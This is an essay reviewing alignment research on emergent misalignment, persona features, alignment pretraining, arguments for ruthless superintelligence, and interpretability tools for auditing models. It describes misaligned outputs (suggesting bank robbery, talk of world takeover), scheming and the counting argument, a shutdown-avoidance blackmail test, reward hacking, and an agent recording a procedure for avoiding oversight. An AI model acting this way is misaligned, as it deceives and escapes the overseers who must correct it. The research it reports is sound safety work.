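A 2025 experiment gave evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model talked about harming people or taking over the world in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

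Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree when fine-tuned, so the fine-tuning was not simply undoing safety training.

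They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They found ten components, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

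In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such components come from. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting a single component raised the rate to 62% without any harmful fine-tuning. The team had picked about 30 candidate components per model by reading descriptions of them, and only a fifth caused misalignment when boosted. But components chosen at random from the same pool almost never did, so the descriptions were useful for choosing candidates.

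The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful components, using these documents as a stand-in because the companies have not disclosed their training data. It found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material reliably did.

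This fits poorly with a simple theory in which models become what they read. It fits persona selection better because, unlike a story about a villain, a villainous answer in the Assistant's place is evidence that the Assistant is a villain. Vetter and colleagues conclude more cautiously that either the question-and-answer format or the model-generated phrasing must matter. Their finding also agrees with one from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

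A model's earlier training also seems to affect where the misalignment shows up. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use that activity to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment is encouraging for the agenda because it shows that traits learned from human writing are linked, so a developer can change many behaviours at once. It is also worrying because a batch of bad answers in one narrow field, perhaps left in the training data by accident, can make all those behaviours worse.

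### Changing what models read about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in its pretraining data, a developer could add better ones. Many fictional AIs are murderous, and much of the technical writing about AI safety describes deceptive machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this material affects behaviour by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

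The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones.

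| What the model read about AI | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to situations they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% could come from models with no strong tendency either way. The extra misaligned documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped on both sets of questions, but much less than adding good examples.

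The benefit lasted through fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Developers could get most of this benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding the documents only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

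One result was the opposite of what the theory would suggest: after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they do not claim to understand the dynamics.

Two limitations matter more for AGI than the small size of the models. Alignment pretraining did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage most likely to override what a model learned from pretraining text.

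### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes agrees that today's models are generally well disposed, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that the reason they behave well is also a reason to expect them to stop.

Pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. When a person in the training text writes a certain word, the model becomes more likely to write that word in the same context. People do not learn from each other this way. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what the queue leads to, but joins it only if they already want ice cream. A language model, however, picks up people's considerate habits without needing a motive for them. Considerate behaviour in human writing is seldom the first step in a scheme, so the model's considerate behaviour seldom is either.

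Byrnes uses partly made-up numbers to illustrate how much imitation contributes to a model's abilities. A random network might produce a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, preference training to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 30%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), about 156, and later training contributes log₂(300), about 8. Byrnes puts imitation's share at 99%, but these numbers give 95%, which still supports the point.

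Byrnes then sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three groups: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn to betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. Preference training removes much of the rude and incoherent behaviour. But it cannot separate the two kinds of kindness, because they look the same to graders, so the model keeps the ratio between them that it learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, by contrast, rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to favour the treacherous kind, and cites reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

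Even a slight advantage in training would eventually make treacherous kindness as common as lasting kindness. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose lasting kindness starts out 99 times as common, and each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of treachery by 1.1. After 48 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97, and the two are about equally common. Byrnes thinks developers can reduce the advantage by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, but he does not know whether they can remove it entirely.

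Byrnes's February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends the argument to superintelligence. He claims that an AI has only two practical ways to find actions that achieve something impressive. It can imitate people who have done similar things, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that language models will never get far beyond human knowledge if they keep relying on imitation, in which case superintelligence will come from another paradigm, and that changing them to go further would make them consequentialists. In both cases, he expects a ruthless system unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

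Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world, and the box is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the models to have built new sciences in that time, some process must have selected which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection has to depend on results, because otherwise errors would pile up, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

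A commenter on the post replied that humans invent things by pursuing results but have social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might copy the whole process, including the instincts. Byrnes answered that models imitate what a person knows at a given moment but not how the person learns. For example, a model might imitate a student before and after a month of studying an area of mathematics without gaining the ability to learn unfamiliar subjects.

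The commenter has identified the weakest step in Byrnes's argument. Byrnes's either/or shows that a superintelligence would need more than imitation, but not that adding consequentialism must erase the dispositions that imitation supplied. Byrnes himself regards people as consequentialists whom evolution made kinder. Researchers can measure how reinforcement learning affects a model's existing character.

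### Does reinforcement learning select characters or replace them?

The reply to Byrnes is that reinforcement learning has so far mostly chosen among characters the model already had. He partly agrees, and the dispute is over how long this will remain true. In *Foom & Doom 2* he describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, and *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* calls it a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

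OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment offers some of the best evidence that training can select a character the model already has. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in four fields, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have taught the model a detailed malicious personality. The model probably had one already. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" or named AntiGPT, a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

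Studies of models' internals also support this view. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. In another study they cite, fewer than 1% of the components that researchers found were specific to the post-trained model. However, Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding components that date from pretraining, which would exaggerate how much post-training works by selection. They also report a contrary result, in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

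Even if reinforcement learning only selects among behaviours a model already has, it could make a rare, deceitful character common if deceit earned more reward. In Byrnes's example, about eight bits of selection raise the rate of correct proofs from one in 1,000 attempts to three in ten, and the same amount of selection could have a similar effect on deceit. The resulting flaws would at least be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which a great deal of human writing helps developers recognise.

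Selection also gives a reason to start reinforcement learning from a good character. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers, those without safety training became considerably more misaligned than safety-trained ones. This did not happen when they fine-tuned the models on written wrong answers. They suggest that the starting point matters more when a model learns from its own attempts. Tice and colleagues hope that alignment pretraining might similarly make a model less likely to pick up a bad goal early and then protect it. No one has directly tested either idea on a frontier model.

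Researchers could settle the matter by saving copies of a model at many points during a long run of reinforcement learning and checking how well its persona still predicted its behaviour in unfamiliar situations at each point. The evidence from 2026 falls short of this. Marks and colleagues say the persona model did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they present this as an intuition. Tice and colleagues did not include this kind of training. GPT-6 Astra's growing control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning shows that this stage can still change a model substantially, but control is an ability, so this is little evidence about the model's motives.

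Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make it easier for a model to develop goals that belong to no character. They think this is more likely if the model is trained on tasks unlike anything a person in a text might do, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

That is close to the future that David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to build. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They expect powerful agents to learn mostly from what happens when they act. Silver has left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion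 dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Silver and Sutton's agents would differ from today's assistants in four ways. They would learn continuously over months or years. They would act through sensors and software as well as conversation. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels, rather than from a person's opinion of the plan. They would also be free to reason in non-human ways, because Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought.

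AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, shows how small the human share of training data can become. It started from around 100,000 human-written proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. That share doesn't measure how much human influence remained, since the early proofs may have shaped everything that followed.

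How much of the character agenda would still apply depends on how such an agent begins. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is already a good enough foundation, so the agent may well start as a language model. It would then begin with a human-derived character, but it is unclear how long that character would last under years of rewards that don't depend on it. An agent that started from random weights, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, would have no characters to select from, and alignment pretraining would not apply because there would be no pretraining to change. A separate language model could still grade the agent against a constitution, but those grades would compete with every other source of reward and would have to produce good behaviour from scratch.

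Silver and Sutton propose a different source of good behaviour, a neural network that would turn a user's goal into a reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network when it chose the wrong signals, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

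In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them follow instructions or care about people. His later post shows why user satisfaction is a risky target. A capable optimiser given the goal "it's good if the human is happy" would try to make happiness as certain as possible, which it could do by forcibly drugging the human. Correction by the user works while pleasing the user is the easiest way to earn a high reward, but fails once the agent can more easily control what the user reports. A character with a sincere dislike of manipulation would offer some protection, but an agent without the human-text prior would lack such a character.

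### Training on text that models wrote

The growing share of model-written training text is a less drastic change, and the experiments on character suggest that on its own it does little harm to the agenda. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write their documents about well-behaved AIs, and those documents produced the largest improvement in the study. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, model-written answers changed behaviour, but human-written documents on the same themes did not. Like the Pleias models, a model trained this way still learns human concepts and characters, but indirectly, through text that other models wrote.

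Each generation of models is now trained on text about earlier ones, so what they learn about AI assistants comes increasingly from real assistants and less from science fiction. Marks and colleagues think this could give later models a more stable character, but it could equally pass on an earlier model's faults. Reading synthetic text is also not enough to check it, because text can carry traits that no reader would notice. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which behavioural traits passed from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data.

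Silver and Sutton object on different grounds that a stronger agent will soon have nothing left to learn from a fixed method of generating data. If they are right, model-written text is a step toward learning from experience, and the real test of the agenda will come when models learn that way.

### Human concepts without human motives

An AI could lose the human-text prior in two easily confused ways. It might lack human concepts such as honesty, or it might understand honesty but have no inclination to be honest.

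Present models have a good grasp of human concepts. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The persona selection model* guesses that the circuitry a model uses to recognise a sandwich probably does the same job as its equivalent in a person's brain, and that models and people differ over words like "virtuous" no more than people differ among themselves. A language model acquires human motives along with the concepts because it learns to produce the behaviour it reads about. Byrnes argues that this is peculiar to pretraining. In other settings, understanding a motive doesn't require sharing it. Hunters, for example, use their understanding of what an animal wants in order to kill it.

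| Kind of system | Human concepts | Human motives | What a written constitution can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with moderate reinforcement learning | Present | Present, through imitation | Select and refine a character |
| Language model after very heavy reinforcement learning | Probably present, if its tasks still involve language | Uncertain | Inform the model, and perhaps still guide it |
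| Agent that learns from experience and studies people | Learned as facts about the world | Only those that its rewards create | Tell the agent what people want from it |
| Agent trained from scratch in a closed world, such as a board game | Absent | Absent | Nothing, unless another system enforces it |

A loss of concepts would be easier to detect than a loss of motives. If a system lacked the concept of deception, a simple quiz would show this, and its developers would know that their constitution was useless. The same quiz would not detect a loss of motives, because a system that kept the concepts could still answer correctly, and could explain the constitution better than the people who wrote it.

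A heavily trained agent might do well on tests like the one Tice and colleagues used, which they say measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A pretrained model acts by outputting its prediction, so its predictions are its behaviour. After reinforcement learning, a model may act differently from how it predicts an assistant would act. To find out whether the agent still has the character they described, its developers would have to test it in situations where the honest action earns less reward and the agent has no reason to think anyone is checking.

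## Interpretability and the reliance on gradient-trained weights

A developer who does not trust a model's output can examine the computation that produced it. Interpretability researchers try to translate a network's internal states into terms people understand. An auditor could then learn that a model represents its input as a test, or its answer as false, even if its output does not mention this. This work could remain useful even if models no longer had to reason in text. But it requires internal states that researchers can read and that keep their meaning after someone has studied them, and some of it also depends on how training produced the network.

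### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. Activations change from token to token, even though the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Most interpretability tools read activations.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations they have already labelled. It gives an activation h the score

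score = w · h + b

where w and b are learned numbers, and a high score might mean "this statement is true". In an experiment that Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, later repeated on other architectures, researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts without Bob could still pick out the right answer from the model's activations while the model gave the wrong one. A probe only finds what someone thought to label, however.

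A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It turns an activation x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from those features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The position paper *Position* (2025) describes a common form of the training loss, which adds a penalty on the size of the features to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + ...)

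For example, take an activation with two numbers, x = (3, 4), and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two features to 3 and 4 rebuilds x perfectly, and so does setting the third feature to 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as allowing exactly K features to be active.

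Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the text that activates it most. OpenAI identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way. A sparse autoencoder can represent an activation only with the features it has learned, so it misses concepts that were rare in its own training data.

### Turning activations into English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

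‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions leading to smaller errors. The loss does not require a description to be readable or true, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so their error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

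Anthropic used the method to look for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one transcript, it declined without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers then checked 50 random tokens per transcript across 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of test awareness, and in seven of those the model never expressed it in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also showed signs of it, and both were about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it does not show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

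The researchers also had an AI agent investigate a model they had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data, the agent found the root cause of this behaviour in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents that had a sparse autoencoder, or could only talk to the model, almost never did. The sparse autoencoder had to learn its features from generic text, whereas the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the target and so inherited what the target had learned.

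Descriptions of a model's activations are often wrong in detail. Their checkable claims about the input were right about 64% of the time for general topics and about 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings by other means. In one such check, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then converted the edit back into a change in the activations. This made the model switch its rhyme about half the time.

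In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions of a small model's activations could reveal things the model did not report well when asked, such as the native language of an essay's writer. But longer training made the descriptions less useful on some tests even as reconstruction kept improving. One likely reason is that a verbaliser can help rebuild an activation by repeating the prompt that produced it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's related finding that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, though with a loss equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. An auditor who reads such a description may be learning more about the prompt than about how the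 model interprets it.

### Three claims inside one assumption

The assumption of gradient-trained weights combines three claims about AGI: it will be a learned network whose internal vectors researchers can access, its weights will stay fixed after researchers study it, and its training will use gradients. The methods above depend on these claims to different degrees.

| Method | Accessible internal vectors | Fixed weights | Training by gradients |
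|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Required | Helpful, but a probe is cheap to retrain | Not required |
| Sparse autoencoder | Required | Important, because features can change their meaning | Not required |
| Natural language autoencoder | Required, in a model that can also write | Important, because retraining is expensive | Not required |

Evolution strategies show why the claims should be kept apart. Instead of calculating a slope for every weight, this method makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well:

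new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × alteration)

Suppose a weight is 2.0 and an evolution strategy tries 2.1 and 1.9, which earn standardised scores of +1 and −1. The average of each change multiplied by its score is (1 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.1)) / 2 = 0.1, so the weight rises. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

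The result is still an ordinary transformer, and a researcher could train a probe on its activations without knowing how its developers had tuned it. The probe usually learns by gradient descent, but the network doesn't have to be trained the same way. However, the tuned models got most of their knowledge from gradient-based pretraining, so they provide little evidence about a network that evolved from scratch, which might organise its concepts differently.

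### Research that depends on the training process

Some alignment research does need training to work in a particular way. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a network as it learns. It draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. The theory compares possible solutions by their free energy, which is approximately

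free energy = n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. The learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty) measures the solution's complexity. It is lower when a larger region of nearby weights works almost as well. Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest free energy.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 100, while a complex one has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 200. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 3,921 and 4,742, and the simple solution is favored because its free energy is lower. With a million examples, they are about 301,382 and 292,763, so the complex one is favored. A learner can therefore switch from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates. Researchers hope to detect such switches during real training runs to learn when a model acquires a new ability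 or goal.

The theorem is about Bayesian learning, and how closely gradient descent resembles it is still an open question. A different training process would require a new argument. Researchers could still estimate λ for any network with a suitable loss function, but they could not assume that it would reveal the same stages of development. However, an AGI whose weights keep changing would be less of a problem for this agenda than for most, because the agenda is about how networks change.

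Many arguments about which goals a model will acquire also depend on the training process. One example is the counting argument for scheming, which Joe Carlsmith discussed at length in a 2023 report. A scheming model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, very many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but only a few are the ones its developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

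Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Networks do generalise, so training must favour some solutions over others, and counting alone is little evidence of which ones. This is a strong objection to simple counting, but it does not show that gradient descent favours honest models. Either side's conclusion about gradient descent might not hold for an AGI produced by evolutionary search, or one whose weights another AI had edited directly.

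### When the weights keep changing

If an AGI learns continuously, an analysis of it could become outdated soon after researchers finish it. Experiments on fine-tuned models give some idea of how quickly this might happen. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took autoencoders trained on four open models and applied them to versions of those models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The table shows the average change in the fraction of variance explained, where −0.10 means a loss of ten percentage points.

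| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Light fine-tuning reduced the autoencoders' performance only slightly, except on the largest model, where it fell most on the prompts an auditor would care about. Even then, the Llama autoencoder did about as well as the Qwen one had on its original model. Heavy retraining did much more damage, making the original autoencoder useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

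A good reconstruction score does not prove that an interpretability tool still works. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models over five generations, each time only on text the previous generation had produced, and compared each generation with a control trained on the same amount of real text. A sparse autoencoder from before the retraining became steadily worse at reconstructing activations, but updating it on each generation largely fixed this. Even so, in one of the models, Pythia-160M, probes that used only the few most relevant features still did worse than in the control, while probes that used all the features recovered. The information remained but had spread across more features. Results for the other model, Gemma-2-2B, were mixed.

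Many different sets of features reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose a pair of features has the values (1, 0) when a model is lying. Rotating the features by 45 degrees might change these values to (0.71, 0.71) without changing the reconstruction. An alarm that goes off when the first feature exceeds 0.9 would then fail to detect the lie.

Training a model only on its own output is an extreme case, and it harmed these models. By the fifth generation, Pythia was worse at predicting the next token in real text, with a perplexity 2.13 times the control's. An agent that learns from useful experience might drift less, or in a different way. The experiment still shows that after an update, developers would have to recheck both what the features mean and how well the features reconstruct activations.

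Retraining interpretability tools to keep up with a changing model could take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, so if a model changed substantially every day, its autoencoder would always be out of date. Updating an existing autoencoder would take less compute than training a new one, and a developer could fully audit the model only after large changes. This would work best if the model learned in batches that the developer could delay.

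Another option is to restrict how the model learns. *From Weights to Features* (2026) freezes a sparse autoencoder and uses it to limit how much a language model's features drift as it learns new tasks. One version lets each task change only the features that the task uses. Another stores a few examples from earlier tasks and keeps their features unchanged. The constraint is meant to preserve old skills, but it could also help keep an audit valid. However, it might stop the model from forming new concepts, which would defeat much of the purpose of continual learning. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead suggests training the sparse autoencoder alongside the model.

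### Transfer to other architectures

Researchers began testing whether these tools work outside transformers before there was much commercial reason to. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues studied Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. Probes worked on Mamba much as they did on a comparable transformer. In the "Bob" experiment, the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more than 70% of the time, even on harder questions than those they had trained on. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to encourage a behaviour, also worked, though its effects were sometimes smaller. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer.

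Later that year, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with transformers and found that most features were similar. The circuits that continue repeated patterns also had a similar structure, although Mamba stored information about each token one position later.

A more recent result is weaker evidence, although it sounds stronger. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of Mamba's features match one in the transformer Pythia. They measured overlap as the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate either, and counted any score above 0.35 as a match. The highest score was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, that score means they share about 58 of every 100 activations.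 The team chose the threshold after seeing the scores and did not check how high unrelated features would score, a limitation it acknowledges.

Some architectures need a different kind of sparse autoencoder. In several recurrent models, each token writes a whole matrix into memory. An ordinary sparse autoencoder works with vectors, so it cannot produce a replacement for one of these updates. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built one whose features have the same shape as the update, then replaced the model's own updates with learned ones, one at a time. At 92.4% of positions, this changed the output less than deleting the update did. For another architecture, Mamba-2, the figure was 88.1%. The same method did no better than chance on a larger Qwen model.

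An interpretability tool can fail on a looped transformer without anyone noticing. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. The Jacobian lens translates activations into words by measuring how small changes at one layer affect a later one, averaged over many prompts. When Wang and Reid treated Ouro as a single stack of 192 layers and aimed the lens at the final output, it showed only punctuation for the first three loops. When they aimed it at the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards.

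The lens could not follow concepts between Ouro's loops because Ouro converts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens at the end of each loop and then encodes them again. Given a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the model represented "Italy" in both the second and third loops, but the lens could not track the concept from one to the other. In Huginn, which has no such conversion step, the lens worked across only about two repetitions. An auditor who used the standard settings could have concluded that most of Ouro's computation represented nothing important.

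Probes may also help with models that reason in internal vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer. Probes on the activations at the answer were the most consistent monitors, whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had labelled examples of the behaviour to train on. Researchers trying to detect sabotage might not have such examples.

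### Would an unfamiliar AGI have sparse features?

All these architectures learned from human text, so their similarity is weaker evidence about an AGI that learned some other way. It is still reasonable to think sparse decomposition would carry over, because a general system needs only a small part of its knowledge at any moment. A system repairing an engine, for example, has little use for what it knows about tax law. If its internal states reflect this, researchers can describe each state with a short list of active features, whatever process trained the system.

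According to the shared-representation hypothesis, different networks tend to learn similar concepts because they model the same world. If this is true, researchers could match an unfamiliar AGI's features to those of a language model they already understand. AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess without human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. But chess has fixed rules and a long human literature, so familiar concepts are easier to find there than they would be in a new science.

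The first objection is that the features are unstable. When Young retrained the recurrent-state autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of its features closely matched the originals. Gupte and colleagues also cite work in which sparse autoencoders did surprisingly well on some standard measures when applied to untrained transformers with random weights. A sparse description therefore does not prove that researchers have found the concepts a network uses.

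Labelling features is also difficult, because people name a feature by looking at what activates it, and a feature that tracks something no human has a word for may look like noise. Natural language autoencoders are more vulnerable to this problem, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of a model that can already write English. If an AGI had not learned language, researchers would need to train a separate language model to interpret its activations, and they would have few known answers to check the translations against.

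The mathematics of sparse decomposition and the practice of testing features by intervening on them would probably carry over to any network with accessible activations, but existing feature dictionaries would not. The quality of feature labels would depend on how much the AGI's concepts overlap with human ones. That overlap is large in language models because of the human-text prior, so interpretability depends on this prior too.

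### Knowledge outside the weights

An AGI might keep much of its knowledge outside its network. Suppose a developer audits an agent before release, and the agent then spends six months recording what it learns in a database. Its weights have not changed, so every probe still works, but the audit did not cover a procedure for avoiding oversight that the agent wrote down in the fourth month. Retrieving that procedure affects the agent's activations, so a probe running at that moment might detect it, but examining the weights alone would not reveal it.

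How serious this is depends on how the agent stores its memory. If it stores notes in plain language, auditors can search them, and the memory may be easier to inspect than the weights. But the notes could use a private shorthand, or look harmless individually and matter only in combination. If the agent stores vectors, auditors have to interpret the memory as well as the network, and the memory may grow faster than they can interpret it.

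Symbolic programs are the most extreme alternative to gradient-trained weights. If an AGI's abilities came mainly from explicit rules and code, there might be no activations to probe or to decompose with sparse autoencoders. Auditors could read the code, trace how it runs and in some cases prove that it never takes a forbidden action. For a small program, this would be far better than anything available for neural networks. But a program with hundreds of millions of lines that machines wrote and kept revising could be as hard to understand as a neural network, even if every line was legible.

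A hybrid system, in which a neural network decides which programs to run and which memories to consult, is more likely than a purely symbolic one. Existing tools could examine how the network makes those choices, but a plan might be split between a network decision that looks harmless and a routine stored elsewhere. Auditors would have to trace information across both, which tools built to read one layer of one network do not yet do.

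## Using each generation of models to align the next

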